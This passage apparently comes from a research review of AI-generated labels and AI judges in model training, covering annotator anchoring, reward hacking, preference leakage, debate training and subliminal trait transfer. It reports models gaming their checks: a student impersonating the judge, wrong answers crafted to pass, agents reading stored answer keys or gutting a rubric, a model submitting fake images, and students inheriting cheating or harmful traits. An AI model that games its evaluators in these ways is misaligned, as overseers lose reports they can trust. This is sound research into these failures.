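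The experiment used quotes from recorded community conversations. Of these, 200 came from New York, where people had discussed vaccines and local support during the pandemic, and 200 came from Boston, before a mayoral election. Community partners had drawn up 20 possible labels for the New York quotes, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and there were 41 for the Boston quotes. In each version of the experiment, five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Each worker took part in only one version.

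A control group saw no suggestions. For the New York quotes, three other groups saw GPT-4's labels. One saw them as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them as options already highlighted on the screen. The researchers repeated the first version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4's suggestions for the Boston quotes.

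The table gives the average share of a model's suggested labels that the crowd also chose for the New York quotes. The first row compares GPT-4's labels with those chosen by people who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions.

| Suggestions shown | Chosen by at least 3 of 5 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's, in three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama's, as text | 65% | 53% | 30% |

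Disclosing that the tags came from AI did not stop people from adopting them, and highlighting produced the most unanimity. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better. They failed simple attention checks about as often as the control group, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

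The researchers then used the human labels to grade the models. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against the control group's labels, but each scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. GPT-4's score on a label about trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

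The suggestions may have helped, for instance by reminding people of labels they had overlooked in a long list, but the experiment had no independent standard of correctness to check this against. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other only moderately, with a score of 0.62. If the suggestions had only helped people find the right answers, both groups should have chosen similar labels, and two models that differ this much would be unlikely to match their own groups equally well. More likely, each group moved towards the labels its model suggested.

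Such a shift can change a study's conclusions. The control group found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest personal motive. The crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, making data tied for the second most common. A preference dataset built this way would count as human-labelled, and the annotators' increased agreement would look like a sign of quality.

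### Passing as one member of a crowd

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's labels can pass for another person's. They took a group of people who had labelled the same items, replaced one with GPT-4o mini, recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, and repeated this for each member in turn.

The team used an equivalence test, which assumes that the model changes the group's agreement by more than an allowed margin and requires evidence to reject that assumption. They based the margin on how much two groups of people differed from each other. An ordinary significance test would be a poor fit, because it rarely detects a difference when there is little data. The data were ratings of 100 films from MovieLens and crowdworkers' verdicts on the truth of 100 political statements about COVID-19 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

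| | Film ratings | Truth of statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, GPT-4o mini replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Allowed difference | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

GPT-4o mini passed the equivalence test on films but failed it on political statements. The failure doesn't show that the model behaved differently from a person, since average agreement hardly changed. People agreed little more than chance on the statements, and the allowed difference varied so much between runs that the test couldn't establish equivalence. Even random labels changed alpha by only 0.008, well inside the average margin, so the test had little power to detect differences. The distribution of verdicts is more informative, because the model's verdicts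 stayed near the middle of the scale and away from simply true or false.

The pass on films is more reliable, because random labels did exceed the margin there. But it only supports using the model in place of one of the 19 raters, not all of them. If copies of the model's ratings replaced all 19, alpha would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the dataset would lose the variety of taste it had recorded.

### Choosing whose judgements to collect

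A developer with a budget for only some human labels can collect more of them from the people whom the model represents worst. Mehrotra and colleagues predicted the model's error from each annotator's age, gender and education, then sampled more from groups with high predicted error. A statistical correction keeps the extra sampling from distorting the estimates. For offensiveness, people aged 50 and over supplied about 26 annotations instead of 22, and the error for their group fell from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But error rose in other age groups, and the average across all of them increased from 3.9 to 6.0. With or without this targeting, the estimates were still far more accurate than the model alone.

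Ding and colleagues, whose method sends confident but disputed AI labels to people, make this trade-off explicit. They give each person i a score U for how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences, and a weight w for any priority the developer assigns. The value of asking person i about one more comparison is roughly proportional to

$$s \cdot w_i \cdot (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

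where s is the expected error of the AI label. With ρ = 1, the last factor disappears and only the size of the error and the assigned priority matter. With ρ = −5, correcting the same error is worth about twice as much for someone whose score is 0.75 as for someone at 0.90.

The simulations again used synthetic preferences, with correct labels for 20% of the comparisons. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population gave that group more than a third of those labels and raised its score by 9 to 10 points. Everyone else got fewer labels, and both the average score and the average for the worst-represented tenth fell. Lowering ρ to −5 undid part of that harm but also reduced the favoured group's gain.

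These choices mattered much less after training. On the two datasets where the team compared four settings of the weights, each measure of how well the trained model predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. Selecting comparisons by expected error beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. So far, there is much stronger evidence that a developer can protect a minority in the dataset by buying more of its labels than that doing so protects the minority in the trained model.

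### The case for a written standard

These comparisons set models against an idealised crowd, but real human labels often fall short of that ideal. Preference labels reflect time pressure (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), fatigue and differences in expertise (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Annotators are also often a narrow group. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, and every annotator in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, a study of evaluative English, was a non-native speaker. A developer who replaces such a group with a model may be replacing a sample that was already unrepresentative of humanity.

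Nakamura and colleagues make the most thorough case that models can match careful people. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same written instructions to 13 models, 165 crowdworkers and three human coders, who worked separately. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the coders' alpha fell to 0.28 and the models' ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders much less than the models did.

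The three coders wrote the paper and were all doctoral students at Harvard with training in political science. Agreement with them is good evidence that models can apply a definition of, say, fiscal policy. It is little help in judging whether models represent people unlike the coders, which GPT-5.2 did badly on offensiveness.

The paper's practical lesson, which holds up better, is to work on the instructions first, use disagreement between models to find borderline texts, and report a range where ambiguity remains. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly fit a category and another 100 could go either way, the reported share should be 30% to 40%.

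Unlike the mixture of tastes and habits behind 40 contractors' choices, a written standard is something anyone can read. They can object to a particular rule, and the developer can then rewrite it. This advantage depends on the model following the text, and in Nakamura's experiment two small models did worse when the instructions became clearer but longer.

The effect of a stricter labeling rule also depends on the task. If a researcher is counting references to an adversary's domestic politics, a rule for mixed cases raises agreement by completing the definition of what to count. A stricter rule about what counts as offensive would also raise agreement, but only by overruling either the annotators under 30 or those over 50.

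## Experiments that train a model against an AI judge

In most of the experiments so far, a model labelled a fixed set of items, and its labelling mistakes did not multiply during training. In reinforcement learning against a judge, however, if the judge mistakenly gives an answer a high score, the student will produce more answers like it.

Suppose a student model can't solve a certain problem. The judge correctly scores 999 of every 1,000 attempts 0, but the remaining one uses a trick that earns a 1, so the judge is 99.9% accurate. If training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 reaches its ideal result, it multiplies the weight of the trick by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The trick then makes up 96% of the attempts, and the same judge is wrong 96% of the time.

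Reward hacking is when a model earns a higher reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a blatant case from Google DeepMind. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The model being trained began to insert commentary into its solutions that posed as the judge's own. In a version with a weakened judge, one such line was "The judge is convinced". The impersonation rate reached about 90% when training was 30% complete, and almost 100% by the time it was 60% complete.

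A student can learn to exploit an error only if the judge makes it consistently, and many judge errors are consistent. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes preference models that favor superficial patterns over qualities people care about, and cites evidence that some of these biases begin as quirks in the training data. Reward models trained on human labels can therefore be hacked too.

### Wrong answers that convince the judge

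A developer who reads the transcripts will notice a solution that impersonates the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) showed that training against a judge can also produce plausible solutions with arithmetic mistakes, which are much harder to spot.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, to make accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results.

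On 1,319 test problems, training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct went from 21% to 20%. The wrong answers accepted after training were neatly laid out and, on average, shorter than those accepted before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's reward, not the training method, had caused the gap to widen.

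How far the judge can overstate a student's accuracy depends on how often the student is wrong. If the student is right with probability a, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, then

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

When a student is right 20% of the time, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 80 points, and the observed gap was 74. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a variant of the test, and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that the model already answered correctly 89% of the time, the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

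The main experiment lowered the model's accuracy artificially, by suppressing its reasoning, but hard tasks also produce low accuracy. On recent programming problems, only about 30% of a smaller Qwen3 model's programs were correct even though it could reason freely, and the gap was 28 points before any training. Just having the judge choose one of 16 programs for each problem widened the gap from 20 to 59 points (on a slightly different count), while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

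Judges that were not used in training also accepted wrong answers. The table shows the share of the student's wrong mathematics answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the student's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

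According to Zhou, a judge that sees an answer rates how plausible it looks because this is easier than checking it. Telling the judge to work out the problem independently didn't help much, since it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the student's answer.

A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes. This judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at 7%. The 72% therefore also shows that the judge wasn't working independently when told to. A developer can run the same test on other judges.

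In a further experiment, the judge solved each math problem without seeing the student's answer, and the student earned a reward only if its answer matched the judge's. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds in each of three runs. This change prevented hacking, but the student's accuracy stayed about the same.

The fix needs an answer that a program can match exactly, and a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, having the judge answer first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. Where the judge is far better than the student, the developer could simply train the student on the judge's answers, since answers that are 93% correct would make good labels.

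Hacking doesn't always occur, even in conditions that favour it. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Zhou's student learned almost nothing from its judge. In an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a student that learned a good deal before things went wrong, which is probably closer to what a developer would see.

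The student was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the student started slightly below that. For each solution, the team sampled eight verdicts from the judge and used the share in the student's favour as the reward. They used the problems' correct answers only for measurement.

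The student's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, so a weaker judge had trained a student better than itself. Accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising. Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the student's steps without checking them.

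A developer who had the correct answers could stop training at the peak, but wouldn't need the judge. Without those answers, the developer can't tell from the reward that the peak has passed.

### Adding a critic

Debate training shows the judge an argument against each solution. In Kenton's version, the student model plays both the solver and a critic, which reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge sees the solution and the critique. If the solver receives a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r, so the critic is rewarded for exposing any trick the solver has learned. The two roles share one set of weights and train together.

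With debate, the judge's agreement with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained close to that level. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over ordinary AI feedback, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when best to stop training. Part of the stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for solutions.

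The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It often pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early trials with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton's team thinks that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players.

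When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply had made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge.

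Several simpler changes failed. Having the judge compare two solutions, as in ordinary preference labelling, led to faster hacking than having it assess one. Adding a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver didn't help. The success of debate isn't yet settled. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in Wells's study, most of which the solver could already solve before training.

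### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge can also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output above work by others that is as good or better. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six current models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee, yet models preferred their own output to better human work.

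In an earlier round of the project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then misread those failures and presented them as a key finding about the models.

More capable judges may not fix this. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Telling models to be fair doesn't help much either. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models chose between candidates aligned with themselves and candidates aligned with others, and most of their bias remained when they were told to be "neutral and unbiased". Choosing candidates is a different task from grading answers, but developers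 commonly put the same instruction in a judge's prompt.

A judge's self-preference can extend to models trained on its outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates three roles: a generator writes training answers, a student trains on them, and a judge scores the student. Preference leakage occurs when the judge is related to the generator and inflates the student's score because it favors habits the student learned from the generator.

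Li's team had three generators, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers. Each generator then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own generator as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two generators in the comparison. If a student wins 62% of the time when its own generator judges and 38% when the other does, its average is 50% and its score is 24%, because 62 is 24% higher than 50.

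When the students were copies of Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student model. The score compares judges only with one another, so it can't show which of them is biased. Two judges with the same preferences would score near zero however biased they both were, so the result for GPT-4o and Llama may reflect shared preferences rather than a lack of bias.

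The size of the effect depends on how closely the generator and the judge are related. The table gives average scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

| Relation of generator to judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

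How much of a model's taste passes to a student depends even more on what the student learns from. The 23.6% score is for students that learned to reproduce whole answers. When the generator instead provided preference labels for pairs of answers, the score was 5.2%. A single round of AI feedback therefore passes on much less of a model's taste than distillation does, though a judge may also pass on other traits.

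The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. But the answers were distinguishable, since a small classifier identified which of the three students had written each one with 82% accuracy. Style seems to account for a large part of the leakage. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on questions with many acceptable answers, such as writing tasks.

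Leakage grew steadily with the share of generated answers in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. A developer who trains on a model's answers and then uses the same model to measure progress will overestimate the improvement.

### A model that rewards itself

In self-rewarding training, the student and the judge are the same model. DeepSeek does a version of this by having a model grade its own answers against a rubric. Yang and colleagues consider automatic evaluation essential to self-improvement, because fixed benchmarks go out of date and human evaluation can't keep up.

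Very little direct evidence shows how self-preference changes over rounds of such training. The closest comes from Zhou, who continued the mathematics experiment for five rounds. Acceptance rose to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy was effectively flat, changing by 2.4 points, give or take 3.5. A developer who relied on the model's own evaluation would have thought that the model improved quickly and then stayed at an excellent level.

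Growing self-preference explains at most part of that rise. After training in the shorter run, the student's own judge accepted 26 percentage points more of the wrong answers, while Gemma accepted 15 points more and Llama 9. Part of what the student learned would therefore convince almost any judge. The rest may work only on its own judge, although Gemma's acceptance rate was already so high that it had little room to rise. To isolate self-preference, researchers would have to score each round's answers with the model itself and an outside judge, and compare both with human scores.

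Self-reward sometimes works. Zhou cites work by Simonds and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on a model's own scores improved its performance. The small PaLM 2 model in Lee's experiment also improved when trained on its own ratings.

### Which remedies work

In Zhou's table, a panel of several judges that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Judges with the same individual acceptance rates but independent errors would have unanimously accepted 47%, so shared mistakes explain only a little of the panel's rate. The main problem was that each judge had become too lenient. Training against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. The rate for an outside judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

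A single judge from a different model family did somewhat better. With Llama judging a Qwen student, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 40 points, compared with 53 to 64 when Qwen models of various sizes judged themselves. Outside judges are also an easy defence against preference leakage and make evaluation fairer, but training against them still rewards answers that merely look right.

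Another option is to correct the scores. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how far a judge's scores move when only something irrelevant changes, such as an answer's formatting. They then compress the scores and add random noise, which limits the average effect of the measured bias. The corrected scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. This helps express doubt about a leaderboard, but it would help less with training, because noise averages out over many answers and a trick that earns an undeserved point still earns it on average. Halving every score has the same effect on the ideal result as doubling the drift penalty β. Li's team tried to correct leakage in cases where people had supplied the right verdicts. Adjusting a GPT-4 judge's scores with a held-out set of examples cut its bias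 from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while the bias was 18.3 points after a change to its prompt.

Reference answers give much stronger protection. In both main experiments, students rewarded for matching a correct answer did better than students rewarded by a judge. But this method requires a source of correct answers, and it can still reward bad reasoning that reaches the right final answer. Kenton's team also found that the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems was larger with reference answers than with a judge, and it doesn't yet understand why.

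Some tasks can be checked even when nobody has written down an answer. Code, for example, can be run against tests. Theory suggests that such outside checks add information that a judge's opinion can't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends letting these checks overrule the judge, but never the reverse. The advice comes from months of running systems that automatically rewrote a model's prompts to improve its score, mostly for reviewing legal contracts.

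Those systems also exploited flaws in the checks. Some agents scored 100% by reading answer keys stored on the machine, when their true success rate was 68%. In another case, a system tasked with improving a judge's instructions for rating code replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been. Wahi's account covers only one team's systems, which changed prompts instead of weights, but training a student model would reward exploiting such flaws in the same way.

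Fresh human labels remain the most general safeguard, because a judge's accuracy on old answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test in which people judge whether a client would accept AI work on freelance projects such as 3D modelling. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the centre's attempt to replace those people with AI judges. Judges calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

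A developer can detect such a drift with few human labels. If people check 400 of the latest answers, they can estimate the judge's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. Correcting the scores takes more labels. Feuer and colleagues cite a result that using a judge only as accurate as the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of correct labels an evaluation needs. People are fallible judges too. Both Zhou and Kenton's team cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

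### Where AI feedback has held up

The best evidence for AI feedback comes from short training runs on familiar tasks, such as the summaries and helpful replies in Lee's experiment, where human raters confirmed the gains. It has also worked for mathematics, even with a judge weaker than the student, as long as training stopped early enough or a critic helped the judge keep catching errors. The risk is lower when the student already gets most answers right, because there are fewer wrong answers that the judge could mistake for correct ones.

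There is much less evidence to support long training on open-ended work. Essays and advice have no answer key, so Zhou's fix doesn't apply. Li's results suggest that judges' tastes have the most influence on such tasks. Of the remedies, debate should transfer most easily because it doesn't need a reference answer, but Kenton and colleagues have tested it only on mathematics. They warn that where there is no objective truth, it may be much harder for a judge to tell a sound argument from a persuasive or flattering one.

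## Experiments on traits that pass from a labelling model to its student

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of the model that made its training data, although the data never mention the trait. A developer who reads through training data may notice flattery or a style that the judge scores highly, but subliminal learning leaves no such visible sign.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first showed the effect with lists of numbers. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists such as "285, 574, 384", and discarded every output that did not fit a strict number format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a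 press release on the published version, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

Harmful behaviour passed in the same way. When a teacher was misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers, its students began to give them too, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same thing happened when the team trained students on the teacher's written reasoning on mathematics problems, keeping only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

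Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspects that the filters missed something, Scientific American reports. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify which ones go with a trait. Better evidence against Hickok's explanation comes from changing the student. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, another developer's model, though a leftover reference to owls should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint. The version in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to models whose base is the same "or behaviourally matched".

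### Why the starting point matters

Cloud's team also proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. If teacher and student started from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The core of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs for some input respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step, at learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by δ:

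$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression is positive when the student's change points in the same direction as the teacher's. It is a square, so it can't be negative, whatever the topic of the input.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why a trait may not pass to a student that doesn't share the teacher's starting model. The toy model answers a question about owls with the number a, and every other question with a + b. Both weights start at 0. The teacher's training raises a to 1, so its other answers rise to 1 as well. A student that trains only on those other answers, with a learning rate of η = 0.1, raises both weights by 0.1 in its first step, so its answer about owls moves towards the teacher's. A student from a different model might answer the other questions with b − a. Training it on the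 same target raises b and lowers a, so its answer about owls moves away from the teacher's.

The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It also doesn't settle whether traits can pass between different models, though they sometimes do. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models whose random starting weights and training data are known. They trained students under many settings and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows their results for the Pythia family, using models with 160 million parameters. The last row pairs Pythia with OLMo, a family with a different architecture.

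| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The result in every row is well above chance, so traits can pass without a shared base model. However, most students without one picked up nothing measurable, and the rest usually picked up little.

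Tang and colleagues also found that number frequency accounts for part of the transfer. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. What carries the trait evidently differs between models. Where it is frequency alone, a developer could detect a skew by comparing the lists with a neutral model's, but couldn't tell from the skew that the trait involved owls.

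### How fragile the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against worrying about trait transfer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and a setting called the rank determines how many. In the paper's tests, transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the text around the question. One Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time with its standard system prompt, which had been present in training, and 13% without it. Before training, the model named them 9% of the time.

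The claim in the title is too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights. But transfer is still fragile, and a change in training can make it appear as well as disappear. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) found that Llama students seemed nearly immune under the usual training method but picked up the trait from the same data when the method changed. The absence of a trait in a student is therefore weak evidence that its data were clean.

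Favourite animals are also about the simplest trait one could pick. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, had it answer unrelated questions, removed anything about counting or spelling, and trained a student on the rest. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of women's names and never for men's. A third teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11% before training.

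In the name and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, not just from the chosen tokens. For the most complex skill, imitating an arbitrary mathematical function, the student learned nothing useful from the chosen tokens except the answer format. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and leave open when such transfer occurs.

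### A judge that only chooses

In all of these experiments, the teacher supplied the text or a full set of probabilities. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through a judge's choices alone, which carry much less information.

A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a second copy acted as the judge. The team measured how much the probability the judge gave each list rose when the judge's prompt declared a love of cats. The list whose probability rose most became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected answer. One student trained on these pairs using direct preference optimization, and another trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A control student trained on pairs ranked by a judge without a favourite animal. The team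 repeated this for lions and pandas, and tested the students with multiple-choice questions about five animals.

The table shows how much the students' preference for the judge's animal changed. The paper gives no unit, but the values are probably percentage points of probability.

| Judge's animal | Labels as given, against control | Labels swapped, against control | Gap between the two | Gap after a second round |
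|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The labels clearly mattered for cats and lions, since the same pairs shifted the students' preferences in opposite directions when the labels were reversed. The preference for pandas hardly changed. The student with the original labels favoured pandas more than the student with swapped labels did on 52% of questions, about what chance would give.

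In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists and the judge labelled them. The paper's table shows that the gap shrank for all three animals, although the abstract mentions effects that strengthen over rounds. When the students simply imitated the preferred lists, the gap grew from 1.2–2.3 in the first round to 1.9–3.7 in the second. It is unclear whether a label loop would amplify a hidden trait, because there were only two rounds and the direction of change depended on the training method.

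Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as carrying one bit, but the labels in their main experiment could carry somewhat more. Picking a best and a worst from five lists allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits per prompt, and the students trained on up to 30,000 pairs. Together, the labels could therefore carry a good deal of information, even if no single choice reveals anything.

A bigger reservation is that no developer labels data this way. Subtracting the neutral judge's score removes nearly everything from the labels except the preference for cats. When the team instead had the judge choose the list it preferred, as judge models normally do, the results were mostly the opposite of what trait transfer would produce. The student trained on the original labels favoured the judge's animal more than the student trained on swapped labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and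 34% for pandas. A judge trained to have the preference gave better results for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

### A judge that only gives scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the subtraction and trained students by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores alone. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the logarithm of the probability it gave that text, and training rewarded each list according to how its score compared with those of the other seven.

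Such training changes a student for many reasons that have nothing to do with animals, so every run had a twin. From the same starting weights, one student trained under a judge that favoured elephants, say, and the other under a judge that favoured tigers. The measure of transfer, S, starts from the logarithm of the ratio between a student's probabilities for "elephant" and "tiger". It is half the difference between the two students' changes in that quantity. For the first training step, S is roughly

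$$S_1 \approx \eta \sum_i d_i\, k_i$$

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list i, and k is how much more probable that list becomes as the student shifts towards elephants.

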